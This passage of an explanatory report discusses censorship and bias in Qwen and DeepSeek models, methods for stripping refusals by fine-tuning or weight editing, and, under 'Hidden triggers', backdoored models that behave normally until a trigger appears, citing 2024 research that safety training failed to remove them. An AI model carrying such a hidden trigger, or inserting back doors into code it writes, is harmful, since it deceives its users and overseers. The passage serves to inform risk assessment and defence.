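Developers can remove much of the censorship. Several groups have fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, or edited the weights most involved in refusing, with little loss of reasoning ability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concluded from this work that R1's censorship is built into the model but not permanent. Interpretic reported that editing the weights of Qwen3.8-27B cut censored answers from 98 to 4, but cautioned that a full answer may still be wrong.

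*Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports Hirundo's finding that "uncensored" Qwen derivatives, whose developers had stripped out the safety training to remove refusals, gave politically biased answers instead of neutral ones. Hirundo then trained Qwen3-Coder to forget the political behaviour. On the company's own 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. The three gaps in code security were also no longer statistically significant, but a different gap between the American contractor and the neutral client remained.

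Users can therefore tell little about a derivative model's political bias from its Korean label. Most developers have no reason to try to remove such bias, so a company that downloads their models would have to test for it or ask the developer.

### Hidden triggers

A more serious worry is that someone could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then to do something harmful. Ordinary tests would miss this if none of their prompts contained the trigger. Researchers at Anthropic built such models in 2024 and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A Korean developer who fine-tuned such a model could pass the behaviour on without knowing.

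As of early December 2026, no one had publicly demonstrated a deliberately planted trigger in a released Qwen model. The closest candidates are Hirundo's code gaps and Cohere's upload, but neither company claimed to have proved intent. Certain topics do trigger the censorship, but anyone can find it by asking about them.

Nobody can rule out a trigger either. Responding to Lambert's remark about companies that avoid Chinese models, Willison pointed out that without the training data, no one can be certain that a model doesn't add back doors (secret ways in) to the code it writes. The same is true of Gemma and Llama, whose makers don't publish their full training data. Methods like the one researchers used on Qwen2.5 may help, but they only compare the kinds of prompts someone thought to include.

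Companies can reduce the risk of insecure code and data leaks without settling whether Chinese models are riskier. A bank that uses Qwen to write software can have people and scanning tools check the code before release, and can keep the model away from customer records it doesn't need. It should take the same precautions with an American model such as Llama.
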